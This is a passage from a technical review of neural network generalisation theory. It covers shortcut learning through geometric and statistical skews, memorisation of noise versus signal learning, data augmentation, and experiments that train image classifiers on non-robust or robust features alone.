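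In the simplest such task, the intended feature is also a single coordinate, equal to the label. The data then consist of four kinds of point, and the classifier with the largest margin ignores the shortcut no matter how close p is to 1. Real networks do use such shortcuts, so this task must leave something out. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two missing factors, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

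A geometric skew arises because fitting more examples takes larger weights. "Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" reports this effect on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 but offers no proven explanation, suggesting that larger samples may contain more unusual examples. Call the training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label the majority and the others the minority. Let w_all be the shortest weight vector on the intended features that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and w_min the shortest that does so for the minority alone. Since the minority is small, w_min can be much shorter than w_all.

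Suppose the lengths are 10 and 1, and B = 1. Using only the intended features then requires a squared length of 100. A weight of 1 on the shortcut gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority a margin of −1. Adding 2·w_min raises the minority's margin to 1, for a total squared length of 1 + 4 = 5, provided that this addition doesn't lower the margin of any majority example. Margin maximisation favours this solution because its squared length is smaller.

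For B = 1 and r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, they prove that the weight on the shortcut in the largest-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_shortcut ≤ 1/r − 1.

Reversing the shortcut lowers the margin of a majority example by twice the shortcut's weight. A majority example with a margin of 1 is therefore misclassified after the reversal if the weight exceeds 0.5, which the lower bound guarantees when r is below 1/16. If r is 1, the upper bound is zero, so the classifier ignores the shortcut.

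A statistical skew affects training that stops after a finite time, even when the geometry is harmless. In the task with four kinds of point and B = 1, the first gradient step raises the intended weight by 1 unit and the shortcut's by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, the shortcut's weight is 0.8 times the intended one after this step. Later steps reduce this ratio slowly, because the gradients shrink as the margins grow. Under the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss, gradient flow gives a ratio of 0.17 at time 1,000 and 0.08 at time 1,000,000. In general the ratio falls in proportion to 1/ln(t), and more slowly the closer p is to 1.

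In this task, reversing the shortcut does not by itself cause errors, even when the ratio is below 1. At time 1,000, the shortcut would also have to be about six times as large in the new data. The effect can matter more in a network, and Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate it. They made two copies of every training image, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed, then repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Repetition adds no new points, so the geometry was unchanged, but the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

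### Noise that fits the exceptions

A classifier can put some weight on a shortcut and still be accurate. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a linear example in which accuracy instead falls below chance. One coordinate equals the label, another is a shortcut ten times as large, and the other 298 are noise. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test data. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got all of them right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it did not.

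The classifier had used the shortcut to classify the majority and sample-specific patterns in the noise to classify the roughly 100 exceptions. If the noise weights are the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, every exception contributes about 298 units to its own margin. The margins of the majority change by random amounts with a standard deviation of about 170, but the shortcut is large enough to offset these changes. This solution needs smaller weights than one that relies on the intended coordinate. Puli and colleagues prove that margin maximisation leads to more reliance on the shortcut in data of this kind, even when there are fewer weights than training examples.

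Given the two accuracies, the classifier would score about 84% on validation data from the same source, while using the intended coordinate alone would score 100%. Part of the failure therefore occurs even without a change of source, because the patterns that fitted the training exceptions do not fit new ones. The fall below 40% comes from the reversal of the shortcut, which makes most examples exceptions.

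This example also better explains spectral decoupling. The penalty discourages large margins, which pushes all margins towards the same value. Weight on the shortcut raises the majority's margins and lowers the minority's, making them less equal. Puli and colleagues prove that, with fewer weights than examples, a classifier with exactly equal margins on this task uses only the intended coordinate. They also point out that the penalty works on these data even though the data violate an assumption of the starvation theory.

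In their own tests, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird. On CivilComments, where mentions of particular demographic groups are a shortcut for toxicity, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. These are averages of two runs. The CelebA gain is much smaller than the one Pezeshki and colleagues reported, mainly because the standard network did far better in these tests. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so some of the earlier gain may have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

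### Whether the intended feature catches up

A misclassified example has a negative margin and keeps nearly its full influence on the weights. At a margin of m = −5, the factor 1/(1 + e^m) is 0.993. If 1% of the examples are exceptions with this margin and the other 99% have a margin of 5, the exceptions contribute more to the gradient than the rest combined. They can therefore keep the intended feature growing, unless the network fits them using noise instead.

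In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied this in a task where noise cannot help, because every step uses fresh examples. The inputs have d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither coordinate predicts the label by itself. The third coordinate is a shortcut that disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples.

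In a two-layer ReLU network, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR rule both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut starts with an advantage of order √d. Once the shortcut dominates, the growth of the XOR weights is multiplied by about e^(−γ), where γ is the average margin that the shortcut produces. The gradient shrinks in the same way as in gradient starvation, but the proof no longer treats the network as linear in its weights.

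If λ is small compared with 1/log d, the network correctly classifies almost every example where the shortcut agrees with the label and misclassifies almost every exception. By then it has trained on about as many examples as it would have needed to learn the XOR rule without the shortcut. Its accuracy on validation data from the same distribution is still nearly perfect, at about 1 − λ.

The outcome seems to be different when λ, the fraction of examples on which the shortcut is wrong, is larger. The shortcut stops growing at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ), where the exceptions pull its weight down as strongly as the majority pulls it up. The average of 1/(1 + e^m) over all examples is then 2λ(1 − λ). This average starts at 0.5 and falls only to 0.18 for a shortcut that is wrong one time in ten, but to 0.002 for one that is wrong one time in a thousand.

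LaBonte and Muthukumar show that in an idealised single neuron, the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. By their formula, this takes about thirty times as long at the smaller value if the XOR weight starts at 0.001. They have no proof for whole networks. In their simulations with ten neurons and a large enough λ, several neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. Starvation may therefore delay the learning of a feature rather than prevent it permanently, if the data contain enough exceptions and training continues for long enough.

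Earlier experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that separate groups of neurons learn the shortcut and the intended feature, and that the network keeps the shortcut after fully learning the intended feature. This would help explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on shortcuts. They also found that the network does not always learn the two in separate phases, which is a problem for methods that identify shortcuts by how early the network learns them.

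Nor does the shortcut always come first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for very wide networks, that the shortcut grows faster early in training if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and α measures how often the shortcut agrees with the label. The factor 2α − 1 is the same as in the first gradient step on the four kinds of point. At α = 0.9, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended feature.

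The amount of randomness in training may also affect whether a network learns a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training examples as players that reinforce either the shortcut or the intended feature. In this model, gradient descent on the full training set settles on the shortcut, while descent on small random batches settles on the intended feature. In the paper's experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches also reduced reliance on colour, but adding random noise to the images increased it.

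The theory rests on strong assumptions, including squared loss and separate parts of the network for the two features, so the experiments are the better evidence. The result is compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, which uses batches so large that their randomness has almost no effect.

### Features that have nothing to do with the label

All these accounts start from a shortcut that is correlated with the label, but a feature that is uncorrelated with the label can also reduce accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of its class, and made the line brighter in the test images, as a faulty camera might. Accuracy fell by at least 27 percentage points.

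In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose a mechanism for such failures. In their model, each input is a sum of core features, which point in opposite directions for the two labels, and background features, which are independent of the label. The core features predict every label, and no two features overlap. The researchers train a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay on these data.

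Early in training, many neurons come to respond almost exclusively to one class. Suppose a neuron is active on 99% of positive examples and 1% of negative ones, and a background feature has an average strength of 0.5 in both classes. Only examples that activate the neuron change its weights. Positive examples push its weight on the background feature up by 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and negative examples push it down by only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The neuron therefore absorbs the background feature along with the core features. In a linear network, every neuron is always active, so the two pushes cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks do not absorb the background feature.

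Suppose that the core features contribute 1 to the neuron's input on positive examples and −1 on negative ones, while the background contributes 0.8 on both. The neuron's input is then 1.8 for positive examples and −0.2 for negative ones, so it separates the classes well. If the background's contribution changes sign in data from a new source, the neuron's input on positive examples drops to 0.2, and its output falls to a ninth of what it was. If the background had contributed more than 1 before the sign change, the neuron would no longer respond to either class after it.

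The background feature itself has a usefulness of zero, so it is neither a shortcut nor a non-robust feature. But the neuron's output mixes it with the core features and behaves like a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training source but may not in others. In the theorem, the loss approaches zero on data from the training source and stays substantial after the shift. The theorem does not show that accuracy falls to chance.

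An experiment with CLIP led Zhang and colleagues to this model. CLIP is an image network pre-trained on a very large and varied collection of images, and it holds up unusually well when the source of the images changes. They trained a new network of the same design to reproduce CLIP's internal representations on the training images, then fitted a linear classifier on top of each network. The new network did about as well as CLIP on ordinary test images, but on shifted versions of ImageNet it closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard networks and CLIP. It did worse still on photographs from wildlife cameras and on DomainNet, a collection of images in different visual styles.

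They argue that shortcuts cannot explain the gap, because any shortcut in CLIP's representations should affect teacher and student alike. This is not fully convincing, because the student matched the teacher only on the training images, where it could have used shortcuts of its own to predict the teacher's representations. The experiment shows that a good training target is not enough to make a network robust, but it doesn't show that contamination is the reason.

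More direct evidence comes from CIFAR-10 images with an added red border unrelated to the label. Visualisations showed that the features a deep network learned from these images differed clearly in colour from those it learned from the originals. This suggests that deep networks, too, learn irrelevant features, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose as a result. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that after pre-training on varied data, a network still has the irrelevant features but represents them more linearly, so that they interfere less with the useful ones.

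## Networks that memorise noise although a signal is present

In Puli and colleagues' example, the classifier used noise to fit the exceptions to a shortcut. A network can also use noise to fit most or all of its training labels without any shortcut. It then does badly on new data from the same source, even if every example contains a feature that predicts the label perfectly.

### Random labels

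Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing the labels of all 50,000 training images with random ones. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, it again reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test images. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything general, which is why random labels are also a useful control when diagnosing a failure.

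Other networks fitted random labels almost as well, and some fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, it still learned 91.18%. However, weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. If these networks could represent only simple rules, they would have had a high training error on random labels. A limited choice of rules therefore can't explain why the same networks do well with true labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks also pick up some structure from the images when the labels are random, and that this training can help or hurt later training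 on other images.

A linear classifier can fit its training labels perfectly using only noise. Suppose there are 100 examples, each with 10,000 independent noise coordinates of variance 1. Fitting the labels exactly means solving 100 equations, w·x_i = y_i, in 10,000 unknowns. Random examples are almost certain to be linearly independent, so there are infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are. One gradient step gets every sign right, and it got nearly every sign right for the earlier noise data with 1,000 examples, but accuracy on new examples stays at 50%.

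Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct examples in d dimensions. For their CIFAR-10 images, this is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in their Inception network.

### A race between signal and noise

With random labels there is no signal to find. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked when a network memorises noise even though the signal is there. Each of their inputs consists of two patches with d coordinates each. One patch is yμ, where μ is a fixed signal vector and y is the label. The other is a random vector ξ that has nothing to do with the label, with standard deviation σ_p per coordinate. Its length is about σ_p√d, so they define the signal-to-noise ratio as

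SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ_p√d).

The network applies the same filters to both patches. After training, the weights of a filter that favours the label +1 are

w = w(0) + γ · μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i · ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²,

where w(0) is the starting point, γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρ_i measures how far it has memorised the noise in example i. Each filter outputs its positive responses raised to a power q greater than 2, so a strong response grows faster than a weak one, as in Li and Li's model. If a is a filter's response to the signal and b its response to the noise in one training example, then early in training

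a grows in proportion to ‖μ‖² · a^(q−1), and b grows in proportion to (1/n) · ‖ξ‖² · b^(q−1).

The factor 1/n appears because all n examples contain the signal, while only one contains that particular noise vector. The starting values of a and b are proportional to the lengths of μ and ξ. The time until the network responds strongly is therefore proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q for the signal and n/‖ξ‖^q for the noise. The network responds strongly to the signal first if n · SNR^q is greater than 1. With q = 3 and 1,000 examples, the two times are equal when the signal is a tenth as long as the noise.

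The theorem makes this precise up to logarithmic factors, which the tilde hides:

- If n · SNR^q = Ω̃(1), meaning at least of constant order, the network learns the signal. For any target ε, its training loss reaches ε and its test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²).
- If n⁻¹ · SNR^(−q) = Ω̃(1), the network memorises the noise. Its training loss again reaches ε, but its test loss is Θ(1), which means that it stays at a constant level however small ε is.

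The theorem doesn't cover a narrow band between the two conditions. Cao and colleagues call the two outcomes benign and harmful overfitting, though "benign" is a slightly odd name here because the successful network barely memorises the noise. The result also requires the number of dimensions, d, to be at least of order m⁴n⁴ when q = 3, where m is the number of filters and n the number of examples. For 10 filters and 1,000 examples, m⁴n⁴ is 10¹⁶. A constant test loss also doesn't by itself determine how many predictions are wrong.

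### Cases on both sides of the threshold

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a version for ordinary ReLU networks that does bound the error rate. They also flip each label with a small probability p, so no classifier can have a test error below p. Gradient descent again drives the training loss as low as desired, and for some absolute constants C₁, C₂ and C₃:

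- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁ · σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂ · σ_p⁴d)).
- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃ · σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

A simpler linear classifier shows where the fourth power comes from. Its weight vector is the sum of both patches of every training example, each multiplied by the example's label, and it is applied to both patches of a new example. If all the training labels are correct, the signal contributes n‖μ‖² towards the correct label. The training noise overlaps with the new noise by chance, which adds a random amount with standard deviation σ_p²√(nd). Dividing the signal's contribution by this standard deviation and squaring the result gives n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d), the quantity in the theorem.

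Suppose σ_p = 1, d = 1,000,000 and 10% of the training labels are wrong. The noise in each training example then contributes about 1,000,000 towards that example's label, right or wrong, which outweighs everything else. The table gives the linear stand-in's accuracy on new examples, measured against their true labels.

| Examples | Signal length | n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new examples |
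|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 16 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.06 | 100% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 6.25 | 100% | 97% |

The classifier in the top row has fitted ten wrong labels and still does almost perfectly on new data, so its overfitting is harmless. The one in the middle row has also fitted every label, but its accuracy on new data is only 58%, which would be hard to tell from guessing on a validation set of 100 examples. Yet every example contains the signal. A classifier that pointed along μ alone would almost never be wrong, because the signal patch would contribute 25 and the noise patch a random amount with a standard deviation of only 5. The middle classifier fails because of sample-specific patterns, and more data from the same source largely fixes this.

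Kou and colleagues ran simulations with only 20 training examples and one label in ten flipped. The signal had length 5 in 100 dimensions, so n‖μ‖⁴ was 12,500 and σ_p⁴d was 100. The test error reached 10%, the lowest possible, while the training loss approached zero. They prove that each example's influence on the weights stays within a constant factor of every other example's, so a few wrong labels cannot outweigh the correct ones.

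The activation function strongly affects whether a network memorises noise. In the top row of the table, the SNR is 0.02, so n · SNR³ is only 0.0008. By the growth-rate argument, a network with q = 3 would memorise the noise in data from which an ordinary ReLU network learns the signal. The ReLU network learns signal and noise in a fixed proportion throughout training, while higher powers amplify a small difference between them. Here a higher power makes memorisation more likely, although it made the classifiers for Min and Vidal's clusters more robust.

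The training method can also affect how much a network memorises. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) proves that adding random label noise during gradient descent can improve generalisation when the signal is weak. Signal learning and memorisation both grow exponentially at first. The label noise then keeps memorisation within a fixed range while signal learning continues to grow. This is probably because random label flips largely average out over the many examples that share the signal, but not over the single example that contains a given noise vector.

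### Rare features and data augmentation

A feature can also be reliable but rare. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) gives the example of a set of images in which most cows face right. A network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the few that face left.

In their model, each example contains one of K features, all of length 1, and a noise patch of length about σ. Feature k appears in a fraction ρ_k of the n examples. As before, learning the feature competes with memorising the noise, but only the nρ_k examples containing feature k help the network learn it. The network learns feature k if nρ_k is well above σ^q, and fits those examples by memorising their noise if nρ_k is well below σ^q.

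Suppose there are 2,000 training examples, q = 3 and σ = 5, so σ^q = 125. One feature appears in half the examples, and fifty others appear in 1% each. The common feature has 1,000 examples, and the network learns it. Each rare feature has only 20, well below 125, so the network memorises those examples instead. Shen and colleagues prove that, once the network fits its whole training set, its test error is at least about half the total share of the rare features, here 25%. The network guesses on the half of new inputs that contain rare features, even though those features determine the label. The theorem covers training only up to that point and does not rule out that the network would learn the rare features much later, as in grokking.

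Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored or cropped images. In the model, the alterations turn each feature into every other feature, just as mirroring turns a right-facing cow into a left-facing one. Each of the 51 features then appears in 2,000 of the 102,000 augmented examples, far above the cutoff of 125, so the network learns them all.

People usually explain augmentation as teaching a network to ignore changes such as a two-pixel shift. Shen and colleagues argue that it also changes which features the network learns first. To test this, they built fixed training sets of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, some of them altered copies of others. When at least half the images were originals, each original had at most one copy, too few to teach the network much about shifts in general. Even so, an altered copy raised test accuracy nearly as much as a new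 image did.

Another experiment used artificial inputs of 15 pixels, with the signal in one pixel and noise in the rest. Unless the noise was very strong, adding examples with the signal in an already common position did not improve accuracy on a balanced test set, and sometimes lowered it. More data from the same source may therefore help little if it mostly repeats common cases.

Augmentation can also weaken shortcuts. Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixels to the upper half of cat images and the lower half of dog images. Moving the row up or down by up to two pixels in each epoch improved accuracy on test images without the row, even though the row's position still separated the classes. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) proves that, for classes with two features each, the network learns both if the augmentation sometimes removes most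 of one. However, someone has to know a suitable alteration. Mirroring turns a right-facing cow into a left-facing one, but no simple change to an X-ray turns a common sign of disease into a rare one.

### Examples stored as features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) shows memorisation in a very small network. The network learned to compress each input of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and then reconstruct it, without any labels. Each number in the input represented a feature that was absent 99.9% of the time, so a typical input contained about ten features.

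The network compressed each training example into a pair of numbers, which the researchers plotted as a point. With few examples, the network stored the examples themselves. Their points formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the positions of the 10,000 features formed no clear pattern. With thousands of examples, the network stored five features as the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, adding data first raised the test loss and then lowered it. This is a form of double descent, in which test performance gets worse and then better again as the data or the network grows.

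Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, but in his networks the stage of general features began at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also varied how rare the features were. Whatever the rarity, the smallest networks began to store features once each one had appeared about ten times in the training data, so the threshold depended on the number of examples containing a feature, as in Shen and colleagues' model.

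Jermyn also put five copies of one example into a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example in place of one of the five features it would otherwise have learned. Duplicates can therefore cause some memorisation even in a large data set. Henighan and colleagues call their study very preliminary, and it is still unknown whether large networks memorise in the same way.

### When memorisation does harm

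The theories of Cao and Kou may overstate the danger of memorising noise, because they assume that the noise is unrelated to the label. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Neural Networks*, object that harmful overfitting is rare in large networks, and they let the noise vary in different directions for different classes. A new example's noise then tends to overlap more strongly, whether positively or negatively, with stored noise from its own class. A ReLU network keeps only the positive overlaps, so they add up in favour of the correct label.

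With equally many examples per class, the benefit of memorising noise depends on how much more the noise overlaps within a class than between classes. Xu and Chen measure this with a ratio. If two classes have noise in equally many pixels, the ratio is 10 when they share a tenth of those pixels and 1 when they share all of them. They prove that memorisation is harmful when both this ratio and the signal-to-noise ratio are small. When only the signal-to-noise ratio is small, the stored noise can still help with atypical examples, whose noise produces an unusually strong response. Such "noise" predicts the labels of new data, so it is a useful feature and not a sample-specific pattern.

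Memorising correctly labelled but unusual examples can help a network classify new inputs. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes data in which many kinds of input appear only once. A network that memorises such an example has some information to use when a similar one appears.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) studied fully connected networks trained with label-noise rates from 20% to 80%. After five epochs, the networks still predicted the correct label for 96% of the mislabelled training examples at the lowest noise rate and 83% at the highest. Memorisation began at around epoch 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 the networks had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, then fell as memorisation grew. Stopping early would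 have avoided much of this loss. Memorisation may not explain the whole decline, because accuracy peaked before memorisation began.

By contrast, *Reason to Rote* (2025) calls the memorisation of wrong labels benign and cites Zhang and colleagues among its evidence. Their results only partly support this. When they randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted every label and still learned from the correct ones, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Some of that rise would have occurred without memorisation, because fewer labels were correct.

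It is also unclear how far the theory of harmless overfitting applies to ordinary data. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all such results for neural networks assume far more dimensions than examples. Kou and colleagues' result requires the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the number of examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. Whether overfitting is harmless also depends on the task. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes that, in most practical settings, overfitting cannot be harmless for networks that generate images by removing noise step by step.

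Memorisation is particularly harmful when the data also contain a shortcut, according to *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024). The network then relies on the shortcut for most training examples and memorises the exceptions, so the training loss reaches zero before the network has learned the intended feature, as in Puli and colleagues' example.

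## Experiments that train on non-robust features alone

A network that memorises its training labels can be very sensitive to small perturbations, and the patterns it memorises don't help it classify new data. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations exploit only such patterns. They built training sets in which the perturbations were the main clue to the right classes, then tested the resulting networks on ordinary images. If the perturbations had contained only patterns specific to individual samples, these networks would have done no better than chance.

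### The relabelling procedure

They made each training set as follows:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. For each image x with label y, choose a target class t.
3. Find a nearby image x′ that the network assigns to t, by minimising the loss L(x′, t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
4. Add x′ to the new training set with the label t.

They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

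For CIFAR-10, the third step took 100 gradient steps on the pixels, with perturbations of length up to ε = 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 brightness values, which run from 0 to 1, changes each by 0.009, about 2 of the 255 brightness levels, so the new training set just looks mislabelled to a person.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class t either at random or as the next class in the list. In the second version, every bird got the label "cat", every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". They tried both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

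| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so all these networks learned something that holds in new images. The large share of dogs in Restricted ImageNet (118 of its 203 original ImageNet classes) can't explain the 64.4%. A network that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if the test set had the same proportions, but the fixed-target set labels dogs as "cat". A network that always gave this most common training label would be right on only about 2% of test images.

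The test is also stricter than same-distribution validation, because the networks trained on perturbed images and then classified unperturbed ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

### Why fixed targets are the harder test

The fixed-target networks are the better evidence, even though they scored lower. The earlier task with one strong and ten thousand weak coordinates shows why. Suppose the attack moves every coordinate by 0.06 towards the target label t.

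With random targets, the strong coordinate starts out uncorrelated with t. The attack adds 0.06t to it, which gives it a correlation of 0.06 with t. This small correlation is enough for gradient descent to put a positive weight on it. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate, with any positive weight, is right on 95% of clean examples, so a robust feature alone could produce high accuracy.

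With fixed targets, t is always the opposite of the true label. The strong coordinate starts with a correlation of −0.90 with t, and the attack raises it only to −0.84. A classifier that learned from this coordinate alone would be right on 5% of clean examples. The attack also moves the mean of each weak coordinate from −0.03t to 0.03t. One gradient step on all the coordinates gives the strong one a weight of −0.84 and each weak one a weight of 0.03. The resulting classifier is right on 99.7% of clean examples, which is possible only because it uses the non-robust feature.

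The perturbation has to be large enough to change the sign of the weak means. If the attack moved each coordinate by only 0.03, those means would just shrink to zero. The classifier would then learn from the strong coordinate and be wrong 95% of the time.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments on the experiments. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), measured how much robust features contributed in real images. Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, because the robustness of linear features can be verified by calculation. A new linear classifier trained on these features alone scored 23.5% on clean test images when it was trained on the random-target set, and 6.81%, which is below chance, when it was trained on the fixed-target set.

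The 23.5% is a lower bound, since non-linear robust features could contribute more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so robust features may explain a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comment suggests. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept Goh's concern in *Discussion and Author Responses* and say it was one of the main reasons they made the fixed-target set.

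A network trained on that set can learn from an image's visible content or from its perturbation, and the two lead to different answers on clean test images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and measured how often the network gave each answer. After training with perturbations of length up to 2.5, it gave clean test images their true label, which matched the perturbations in training, 33.2% of the time. It gave them the next label in the list, which matched the visible content in training, 27.3% of the time. When the attack could instead change each brightness value by at most 8/255, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks trained on their fixed-target set relied more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Nakkiran's results suggest that this depends on the attack.

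### Weak signals or contaminated ones

The fixed-target result also helps with the known flaw in the formal definition, which admits mixtures of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless one. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) examines this for linear features. If f(x) = a·x/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a·x and the mean is 0, its agreement with the label under the worst perturbation of size ε is

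E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖*/σ,

where ‖a‖* is the furthest that a perturbation of size 1 can move a·x. The first term is the feature's usefulness and the second its fragility. For the average of the ten thousand weak coordinates, with ε = 0.06, this gives 0.95 − 1.90 = −0.95, as before.

Goh calculated the usefulness and robustness of the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. The fine-grained directions were less robust than the coarse ones but also less useful, and none was both useful and non-robust. To get such a feature, Goh had to combine either many weak, non-robust signals or one robust, useful direction with one that was neither.

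The two constructions lead to different results when the targets are fixed. In the mixture, the attack changes only the useless part, while the robust part stays correlated with the wrong label. On clean images, the useless part doesn't help and the robust part leads to wrong answers, so the new network should do worse than chance. Mixtures alone therefore can't produce an accuracy of 43.7%. That result fits many weak signals adding up to a strong one, although neither Goh nor Ilyas offers a definition that separates the two cases.

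### A training set with only robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing non-robust features from the training data to see whether ordinary training would then produce a robust network. They took a robust network and recorded the outputs g(x) of its last hidden layer, which feed the final linear classifier. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps to minimise

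‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖.

They gave the finished image x_r the label of x. The features the robust network uses have nearly the same values in x_r as in x. Any other features should come from the starting image, which was unrelated to the label. As a control, they made a second dataset in the same way, using a standard network. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 test images, unaltered and under attacks of two sizes.

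| Training | Unaltered | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the standard network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, which supports the claim that brittleness depends partly on the data as well as the training method. The images in the control set (bottom row) mostly looked like their random starting images, so most of their labels would seem wrong to a person, yet the network trained on them still classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results when the new network had a different design from the one used to make the images, so the images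 can't have worked merely by encoding the first network's weights.

Training on the filtered images still gives much less robustness than adversarial training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a robust set of the same kind and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The network classified about 19% of images correctly under attacks of length 0.5, and 12.37% when each brightness value could change by up to 4/255. Without data augmentation (mirroring and cropping), the 19% fell to 8.24%. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that robust features alone can't make a network robust and that the training method must also change.

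Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap but explain it differently. When an attack could change each value by up to 8/255, adversarial training gave 61.6% accuracy and ordinary training on a robust set gave only 2.0%. They then used the same procedure as before to build another training set from the features of the network trained on the robust set. The new images looked much more like their random starting images than like their labels, as in the non-robust control, which suggests that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. If so, the robust set had contained them all along, perhaps because a robust feature in one network is a combination of simpler patterns that another network can use separately.

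### Adversarial examples that contain no useful features

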